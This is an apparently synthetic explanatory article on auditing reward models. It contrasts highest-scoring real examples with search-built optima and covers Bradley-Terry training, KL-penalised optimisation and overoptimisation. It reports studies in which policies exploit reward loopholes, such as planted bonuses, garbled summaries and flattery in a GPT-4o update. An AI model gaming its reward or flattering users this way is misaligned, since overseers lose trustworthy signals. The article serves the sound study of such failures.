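# Synthetic Optima and Dataset Exemplars as Evidence of What a Learned Reward Values

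## Reward models, classifiers and the two ways to question them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which represents how much people would like the response. Developers fit it to human judgments, then use it to train another model, usually a chatbot, or to choose among that model's outputs. An image classifier, which is an older and simpler kind of model, takes a picture and returns one number for each category on a fixed list. In both cases, training produces the scoring rule from examples, and the rule is spread over millions or billions of weights, so no one can simply read it. A person who wants to know what the rule favours mostly has to work from inputs and their scores.

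There are two common ways to find out what a reward model or classifier scores highly. An auditor can run a large collection of real inputs through the model and look at the ones that score highest, or can have a computer build an input step by step to raise the score as far as possible. The first has a long history in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with the experiments of the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain positions and angles. With an artificial network, one can also calculate how each pixel should change to raise the response, because the response is a formula.

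Saying that a reward model "values" bold text means that adding bold text to a response, while changing nothing else, tends to raise the reward. It does not imply that the network has wishes or intentions.

### How a classifier scores an image

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical case, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. For an image I, the last layer computes a score S_c(I) for every class c. This is the classifier score, or logit. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

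P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is 148.4/169.5, or 0.88. If a change to the photograph lowers the cat score to 0 but leaves the dog score at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.99, even though the network scores the picture as no more dog-like than before. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score rather than the probability, and auditors who want to know what a classifier looks for in dogs normally do the same.

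### How a reward model scores a response

Builders of reward models usually start from a language model, which already turns text into internal vectors, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such models, writes the result as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the network's final internal vector at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and w and b are learned weights. In one widely used open model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 entries. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, so a response of three words and a response of three pages each get exactly one number.

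The numbers come from comparisons. An annotator, or sometimes another language model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the other y⁻. The link from scores to choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which every item i has a positive strength p_i and beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the next step. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r_i), and the probability becomes sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training then looks for weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

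loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

For example, an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" One lists four steps, the other recommends a dry cleaner, and the annotator prefers the list. The table shows invented scores for this pair as training proceeds.

| | r(x, y⁺) | r(x, y⁻) | Difference | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss |
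|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Later | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Later, with 10 added to both scores | 11.8 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The last row matters for auditing. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to the wine question would not change it. A reward of 11.8 is therefore neither high nor low in itself. The loss also does not determine how the reward of a response to the wine question should compare with that of a response to a question about tax.

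The loss also doesn't depend on why the annotator preferred the list. The annotator may have wanted practical steps, liked numbered lists, or taken length as a sign of effort. A reward model can lower the loss by using any attribute that correlates with winning, whether or not it was among the annotator's reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, gives length as its example of a predictor that a reward model may learn.

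*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) compares reward models to classifiers by treating the two responses in a pair as two classes. The softmax over two scores equals the sigmoid of their difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Likewise, adding 10 to all of a classifier's class scores for one photograph leaves its probabilities unchanged. So when an auditor ranks different photographs by their dog score, the ranking relies on comparisons between images that the training loss never made directly.

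Reward models can also score images. Developers of image generators train them with the same loss, on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Some models with similar names instead predict whether a solution, or each step in it, is correct. Below, "reward model" means a model that learns from preferences.

### Why look at the reward itself

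Most people encounter a reward model only through its effects on a chatbot's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has the chatbot write responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward, without any further training. One could study the finished chatbot to learn what the reward model values.

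If we wait until a problem appears in the trained model, the reward has already shaped that model. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI noticed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. Its staff later traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this signal favoured outputs with creature words over outputs for the same task without them. By the time they found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too.

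An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the tests before launch looked good and trial users liked the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. One suspected cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

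A finished chatbot is also imperfect evidence of what its reward favours. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF normally includes a penalty for straying from the original model, and that developers add separate training in refusing harmful requests. Both affect what the chatbot writes, so a bad habit could come from the reward, the original model or some other stage. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for establishing what the reward model favours before scaling up reinforcement learning, while a developer can still retrain that model or add other signals.

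The chatbot is still worth examining, because inspecting a reward shows which behavior it favors but not how training on it will change the chatbot. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI blamed several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal, and an audit of the thumbs-up signal alone might have caught only part of the problem. The goblin reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, yet the word "goblin" spread to responses written without that setting, and no one could have predicted how far by inspecting the reward.

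### Exemplars and optima

Write s(z) for the score of an input z. For a classifier, z is an image and s is the logit of one class. For a reward model, z is a prompt together with a response and s is the reward, and it often makes sense to hold the prompt fixed and vary only the response, since that is the comparison the loss was built on. The two methods are then

dataset exemplar = argmax of s(z) over z in D

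synthetic optimum = argmax of s(z) over z in X

where "argmax" means the input at which the score is greatest. D is a finite corpus of real inputs that the auditor has chosen. X is the set of all inputs the model can accept, realistic or not.

Auditors find the exemplar by scoring every item in D and sorting by score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) states the method in this form for single units inside a network, with D a set of images that the network had not seen in training. Auditors usually keep several of the top items, often nine for images. The result is exact, but only for that corpus. A different D gives different exemplars, and an attribute absent from D cannot appear among its exemplars, however strongly the model would reward it.

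X is too large to sort. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of one much-studied classifier, has 154,587 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 370,000 digits. Text is manageable only at the shortest lengths. Christian and colleagues could score every one-token response to a prompt because the models they studied have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses and about 10^51 ten-token responses.

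The auditor therefore has to search for an optimum. Simonyan and colleagues looked for an image that maximised a class score minus a penalty for extreme pixel values. They started with a blank image and repeatedly calculated how a small change in each pixel would alter this total, then moved the pixels in the direction that raised it, keeping the network's weights fixed. This kind of search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. In practice, a synthetic optimum is whatever the search returned, and it depends on the starting point, the penalty and when the search stopped, much as an exemplar depends on the corpus. Every item in D is also in X, so the true maximum over X is at least as high as the best score in D, but a search may return something that scores lower than a real example. When that happens, the auditor learns that the search missed the maximum, but very little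 about the reward.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The two methods differ most in which inputs they search. A model's training distribution is the population from which its training examples came, including how often each kind of example occurs in it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines data as in-distribution when inputs and labels occur together with the same probabilities as in training, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. That definition applies to whole datasets. A single input is usually called out-of-distribution in a looser sense, when inputs of its kind were absent or very rare in training.

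Tamang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs sitting in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right label is still "dog", but training has done little to make the network produce it for such an image, and if the network had come to rely on the grass, the score could take any value.

LeVine and colleagues took a reward model trained on English summaries and tested it on the same material in French, Spanish or German. A good summary is still good in French, so there is a right answer. They also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and acknowledged that with enough scrambling it is unclear whether the original preference holds. The reward model returns a score even then, because it always produces one, and the score alone does not show whether it is reliable.

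A reward model's "training data" can mean two things, because the model is trained first on the large body of text behind its language model and then on a much smaller set of preference pairs. French may be common in the first set and missing from the second. LeVine and colleagues suspected something similar in their own case.

Exemplars come from a corpus, so they are only as unusual as its contents. A search can end at inputs that nobody has ever written or photographed, unless the auditor constrains it. Some of these strange inputs matter a great deal, because ordinary use of the reward also leads away from its training data, while others will never occur outside the audit. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how ordinary use does this. People compare responses from one version of a chatbot, and training against the reward then produces a different version, which may favour lengths,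 formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. If this goes far enough, the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

Suppose an auditor has both results for one reward model. The top responses in the corpus are long, polite and full of bold headings, and the search has returned a short string of exclamation marks and half-words that scores higher than any of them. The reward may value bold headings, or only the thoroughness that tends to come with them. The string may be a loophole that a chatbot under training would find, or an artifact of the search that explains nothing about ordinary scores. Szegedy and colleagues warned that looking at top-scoring images from a dataset leaves the model's behaviour on all other inputs unexplained. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on synthesised images, argues that such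 a search separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. The auditor has to decide how far to accept each claim, and therefore what each kind of example shows about what the reward values.

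## Choosing which inputs the audit must cover

An auditor who asks what a reward values may mean how it ranks ordinary inputs, how it ranks the outputs of a policy trained on it (here usually a chatbot), or how it ranks every input the reward model can accept. A reward model can rank forum posts sensibly and still give its highest score to a string of symbols, so the right question depends on how people will use the reward.

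| Use of the reward | Inputs that matter | A failure that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering natural data | Items like those in the collection | Long wrong answers outrank short correct ones |
| Training a policy | Outputs the policy writes during and after training | A catchphrase that raises the reward becomes common |
| Screening what adversaries submit | Anything a person can type or upload | A string of symbols gets a harmful request past the filter |

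Suppose a developer uses a reward model only to score ten million answers from a web forum, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth as training text. A string of half-words that would outscore all of them does no harm if nobody has posted it, so the auditor can learn most of what matters from the forum's answers.

The auditor has to choose the right prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models rewrite responses to add or remove one attribute, and compared the rewards that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model, gave the two versions. On a broad mixture of prompts, putting the content into a list changed the reward by 0.02 on average, with a 95% interval of ±0.14. On requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30 (±0.28). An auditor who sampled only the broad mixture would report no preference for lists and mislead anyone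 using the model to rank how-to guides.

Training a policy on the reward moves its outputs away from the reference model's, so the auditor has to judge a population of outputs that doesn't exist yet. The same is true of image generators trained on a reward.

If a platform relies on a classifier to block harmful requests, the rarity of inputs that fool it offers no protection against an attacker, who can try thousands of odd strings and needs only one that works. The auditor should search as hard as the attacker would, and count a strange synthetic optimum as a finding even if no chatbot would ever write it.

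### Rewards that agree on all the data

Suppose a developer trains a network to score photographs by how clearly they show a footballer. Let s = 1 if the photograph contains a striped shirt and b = 1 if it contains a ball, with 0 otherwise. In the data, every photograph of a footballer contains both and every other photograph contains neither, so (s, b) is always (1, 1) or (0, 0). Here are three rewards that the network might have learned.

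| Input (s, b) | In the data? | Reward s | Reward b | Reward (s + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), neither | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), both | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), stripes only | No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), ball only | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rewards have the same training loss and the same dataset exemplars. A filter would also make the same decisions with any of them, as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. But which reward the network had learned would matter for an image generator, because a generator can draw stripes without a ball.

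A search can distinguish these three rewards, which no number of exemplars from this corpus could do. Reward s rises with s and ignores b, reward b rises with b and ignores s, and the average rises equally with both. If the search starts from a blank picture at (0, 0), follows the slope upward and stops when a feature reaches 1, it ends at a picture with only stripes for reward s, only a ball for reward b, and both for the average.

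But much stranger rewards also fit the data. The quantity (s − b)² is 0 on both inputs in the data and 1 on the other two, so the reward s + c(s − b)² fits the data perfectly for any number c. With c = 10, stripes alone score 11 and a ball alone scores 10, while the best real photograph scores 1. The search from a blank picture would return stripes alone for this reward, as it would for plain s. To distinguish the two rewards, the auditor would have to score other inputs, such as a ball alone.

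Real reward models differ in a similar way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Pairs built on language models pretrained with different random seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful answers. Some of those winners may have been nearly equal in quality, so the disagreement rate doesn't measure how much quality was at stake. It shows that the preference data did not determine which response should win, even when selecting from only 16.

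### How much a rare response gains from training

Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. For a fixed prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and π(y) for the probability under the new policy. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

(average of r(y) over responses from π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

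where the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model seldom writes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, and a larger β makes it cheaper to move away. (Some papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here, so their large values mean low pressure.)

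This problem has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe as what reward training approximates:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = (1/β)[log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π = π*.

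A prompt with three possible responses shows what the formula does to a rare one. An ordinary response has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, a good one has probability 0.0999 and reward 2, and a junk one has probability 0.0001 and reward 10. The quality column below assumes that the first two are worth their rewards to people and that the junk response is worth 0.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Junk | Average reward | Average quality | KL (nats) |
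|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 6.12 | 0.38 | 4.77 |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 9.21 |

At β = 0.5, a reader would find the policy's output much improved and would see the junk in about one response in 80. At β = 1 the junk is the most common response, and at β = 2 there is almost nothing else. In this small example of overoptimisation, the average reward rises throughout, but quality peaks at about 0.59 near β = 0.8 and then collapses.

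The formula also tells us when one response overtakes another. Response y becomes more probable than y′ once β times its lead in reward exceeds log(π₀(y′)/π₀(y)). The junk is 999 times rarer than the good response, the logarithm of 999 is 6.9, and its lead is 8 points, so it takes over at β = 6.9/8, or about 0.86. An auditor can do the same sum for a real synthetic optimum by asking how probable the reference model makes it. (Whether its high reward is an artifact of the search is a separate matter, which needs its own tests.)

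Best-of-N sampling selects the junk whenever it appears among the N responses. The chance that it appears is 0.16% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000. So if a developer only picks the best of 16, the auditor can limit the audit to inputs close to ordinary outputs.

### What happened when researchers optimised harder

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between summaries. They varied the KL penalty to get policies optimised to different degrees, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward and the labellers' preferences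 moved in opposite directions.

One of these policies had reached a KL of 250. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a profane plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and old scars followed the same template, with three question marks and then the words "negatively effecting". Stiennon and colleagues noted that such summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the post. An auditor could easily have missed this template. It would not appear among dataset exemplars, because people on Reddit don't write this way, and an unconstrained search might well have returned text unrelated to the post.

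For a summary of 50 tokens, a KL of 250 nats is 5 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token about 150 times as probable as the original model did. Best-of-N sampling stays much closer to the original model. Its KL is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 samples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more precisely. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model chose the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a policy against each proxy and watched the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL, and a and b are constants fitted for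 each proxy and each method, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. A stronger KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

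They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. The gap between 10 nats and 250 therefore exaggerates how much harder the summarisation policy was optimised against its reward.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the gold score fell, rather than levelling off, mainly because of responses unlike the proxy's training data. If the proxy has learned to reward length, for instance, optimisation can push answers past the point where extra length helps. Independent noise in the proxy score would not be enough to cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy score x, the average gold score is then x · Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). This average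 always rises with x, though if half the variance is noise, it rises only half as fast as the proxy score.

The outputs can look like ordinary text. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a fluent sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the right answer. So the gold model was an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and its curves show how one reward model diverges from another. The summaries provide the evidence that people's own preference for the outputs falls.

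In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) connect the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons. Their measured peaks fitted √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Extra data therefore allows only a little more optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 not quite doubles log M, and with it the KL that a developer can use before the reward stops being a useful guide.

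### Why equal biases take hold at different times

The formula for π* describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training works from samples, so it cannot reinforce something the policy never writes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters by planting biases of a known size. They used rubric-based training, in which a language model judge, instead of a reward model, scores each response against written criteria. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had one chosen attribute, then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the total. They recorded the original score separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive training.

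The experiments covered eight combinations of bonus and task. VerInstruct is a dataset of instructions to follow, and HealthBench consists of medical questions. The onset is the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the attribute had both passed a threshold. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, divides the odds of finding the attribute in successful responses by the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value below 1 means the attribute was less common in successful responses.

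| Task | Attribute that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A warm, polite tone | | None |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
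| HealthBench | A warm, polite tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | A fixed three-part format | | None |

The bonus was always the same size, but the policy began to exploit it anywhere between step 68 and step 478, or not at all. Wang, Hao and colleagues call the time to onset a bias's discoverability. Within each task, biases with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. They attribute this to training for good answers, which also reinforces whatever tends to accompany those answers, so the policy uses the attribute and collects the bonus more often. They suspect the two biases without an onset were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across in time.

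Exploitability, or how fast a policy exploits a bias after the onset, depended on a different factor, possibly how hard the attribute was to produce. In five of the six runs, use of the attribute rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the run with the three-part format. When asked for each attribute directly, Qwen3-4B produced this format in 66% of attempts and the other attributes in 95% or more, so the run may have been slow because the format was hard for a small model.

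Changing the size of the bonus helped to separate the two. On HealthBench, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the closing phrases from step 133 to step 70. On VerInstruct, the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, regardless of the bonus size. These results come from a handful of runs with one small model, and six onsets cannot rule out other explanations, such as how common each attribute was at the start. Still, an auditor who knew only that the reward added 0.5 for self-praise and 0.5 for a polite tone could not have predicted which would cause trouble first.

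### Biases that training may never reach

Many synthetic optima are far too improbable for training to produce. An optimum of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference model, has a log-probability about 208 nats lower than an ordinary response of the same length whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 3. At β = 1, the optimum's reward would have to be about 208 points higher for it to become as common as that one response. *SAGE* (2026) proves a general limit. If only a fraction p of the reference model's outputs get any reward, and none gets more than R, the best policy under the KL penalty can shift the probability of any set of outputs by at most (exp(βR) − 1) · p. With R = 5, β = 1 and p = one in a billion, that is about 0.00000015. With the same R and p, the limit exceeds 1 at β = 5, so it no longer constrains the policy.

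Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher reward to a response with triple spaces between its words. They acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because text with those features can be very far from what the reference model writes. They argue for looking for such biases anyway, since it is hard to predict which ones will emerge during optimisation.

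Choosing these inputs is hard partly because a policy can learn an attribute without producing the exact string that a search returned. Suppose an attribute adds 5 points to any response that has it, and responses with and without it are otherwise equally good. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the attribute by exp(5), or about 148. If one response in a thousand has the attribute before training, about 13% will have it afterward. The auditor should therefore ask how often the reference model produces anything with that attribute, which is usually far more often than it produces the optimum.

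The reference model's probabilities can also falsely reassure an auditor. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared two language models by the log of the ratio of their probabilities for each token. The largest log ratios often belonged to junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This works when both models already exist, but before training an auditor has only the reference model. Weighting by its probabilities alone would put "postponees" at the bottom of the list.

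## Collecting and reading the highest-scoring real examples

An auditor can find dataset exemplars by scoring a corpus and sorting it by score. It is harder to determine what the top examples share and whether that explains their scores. A workable procedure for a reward model has six steps.

1. Choose a corpus that resembles what the reward will score in use, with several responses to each prompt.
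2. Set aside half of the prompts, with all their responses, for checking.
3. Score the responses in the other half, and rank each one against the other responses to the same prompt.
4. Draw about 20 responses each from the top, the middle and the bottom, shuffle them, and note the attributes of each one before looking at its score.
5. Describe what the top responses have and the bottom ones lack, in words that someone else could apply. "At least three bold headings" will do, but "well organised" won't.
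6. Have someone who can't see the scores mark the attribute on the held-out responses, and test whether responses with it outscore responses to the same prompt without it.

The middle and bottom samples help an auditor avoid mistaking a feature that is common throughout the corpus for one the reward favours. If 18 of the top 20 responses have bold headings but so do 17 of the bottom 20, the headings in the top responses are little evidence that the reward favours them. An auditor can follow the same steps for an image classifier, using the class score instead of the reward and leaving out the prompts.

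The last step is necessary because people and language models can find something in common among almost any 20 texts. An auditor who tests 20 worthless descriptions at the 5% level should also expect one to pass. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automated steps 5 and 6. One language model looked at five pairs of responses that differed in a similar way and described the difference. Another then judged, for 300 held-out pairs, which response fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments correlated with the measured difference, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

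The same kind of reading works on a reward model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collected the texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe them. One feature was active on structured text about calculation, programming or mathematics.

### Ranking responses within a prompt

The auditor ranks responses within each prompt because the comparisons don't determine how responses to different prompts should rank against each other. As the wine-stain example showed, adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, since c(x) cancels within each pair. The rewards r(x, y) and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) therefore fit the comparisons equally well, but because c(x) can differ between prompts, they can rank responses to different prompts in different orders.

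The table gives invented rewards for six responses, three to the question about red wine on a shirt and three to a question about tax. Here c(x) is 10 for the wine question and 0 for the tax question.

| Prompt | Form of response | r | r′ | Difference from the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | List | 3.0 | 13.0 | +0.83 |
| Wine | List | 2.5 | 12.5 | +0.33 |
| Wine | Prose | 1.0 | 11.0 | −1.17 |
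| Tax | List | 9.0 | 9.0 | +1.17 |
| Tax | Prose | 7.5 | 7.5 | −0.33 |
| Tax | Prose | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.83 |

Within each prompt, every list outscores every prose response under both r and r′. But an auditor who sorts all six responses by r finds the tax responses on top, two of them in prose, and the reward appears to favour prose, which averages 5.2 against 4.8 for lists. Under r′ the wine responses are on top, and lists average 11.5 against 8.5 for prose. The differences in the last column are the same for r and r′, averaging +0.78 for lists and −0.78 for prose. Auditors can compare these differences across prompts because a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88 whatever the question.

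In real reward models, the prompt accounts for much of the score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in reward, but effectively none of the variation in human ratings (the estimate was −1%). A list of top responses pooled across prompts would therefore tell an auditor a good deal about which prompts score highly.

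But the prompt's share of the score carries some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used each model to pick the best 30% of responses from HelpSteer, an older dataset in which some prompts do have better-rated responses than others. Responses picked by raw score had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. When the researchers first subtracted the average reward of 12 other responses to the same prompt, that average fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. It fell even for the models trained only on comparisons, perhaps because one set of weights scores every prompt, so what a network learns about good answers to one question affects its scores on others.

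An auditor should use the ranking within prompts to find out which attributes of a response raise the reward. If a developer will use the reward to filter a mixed collection, the auditor should also read the pooled ranking, because the filter will use it.

Some training methods do restrict c(x). Training a model to predict ratings penalizes any difference between its average score for a prompt and the average rating for that prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory requires both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. If annotators also compare answers to different prompts, the loss includes the difference c(x) − c(x′), so training constrains it.

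### Rubrics and regressions from real pairs

Reading a few dozen responses may turn up two or three attributes. ARGO, a method that Sodhi and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a whole dataset of real pairs to produce a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. A language model acting as judge reads the rubric and estimates how likely the first response in each pair is to win. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises

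average over pairs of KL(P_reward ‖ P_judge)

where P_reward is the reward model's probability that the first response wins and P_judge is the judge's. If the reward model gives 0.9 and the judge 0.6, the divergence is 0.23 nats, and if the judge gives 0.85 it is only 0.01.

In each round of the search, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of pairs to see how closely it matches the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the better kinds of rubric, and a summary of what worked is added to the next round's instructions.

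Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on data from a general group similar to ChatGPT's users (Population A) and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (Population B). The rubric for Population A ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed likely biases towards answers that accept the user's premise or sound confident, and against answers that refuse to guess. The rubric for Population B favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details, menus of options, and false claims of action, such as saying that an email had been sent. The prompts and responses also differed between the groups, so the raters' tastes alone don't explain the contrast.

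Sodhi and colleagues also fitted rubrics directly to the raw choices of Population A. These rubrics reached a held-out accuracy of about 64%, compared with about 76% for rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices. The researchers think the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices. Even with the better rubrics, the judge gets about one pair in four wrong, so either the rubric leaves out much of what determines the reward or the judge misapplies it. Some of the agreement must also come from the judge's own preferences, which would affect its choices under almost any rubric.

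A separate test used a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages look. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. An example like this is easy to understand and comes from the kind of input the model was built to score, which is a large part of the appeal of real data. (Natural images have also helped people predict how vision networks will respond.)

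A rubric doesn't state how many points each attribute is worth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated this with a regression, and they call the result a feature imprint. For prompt i and response y, they wrote

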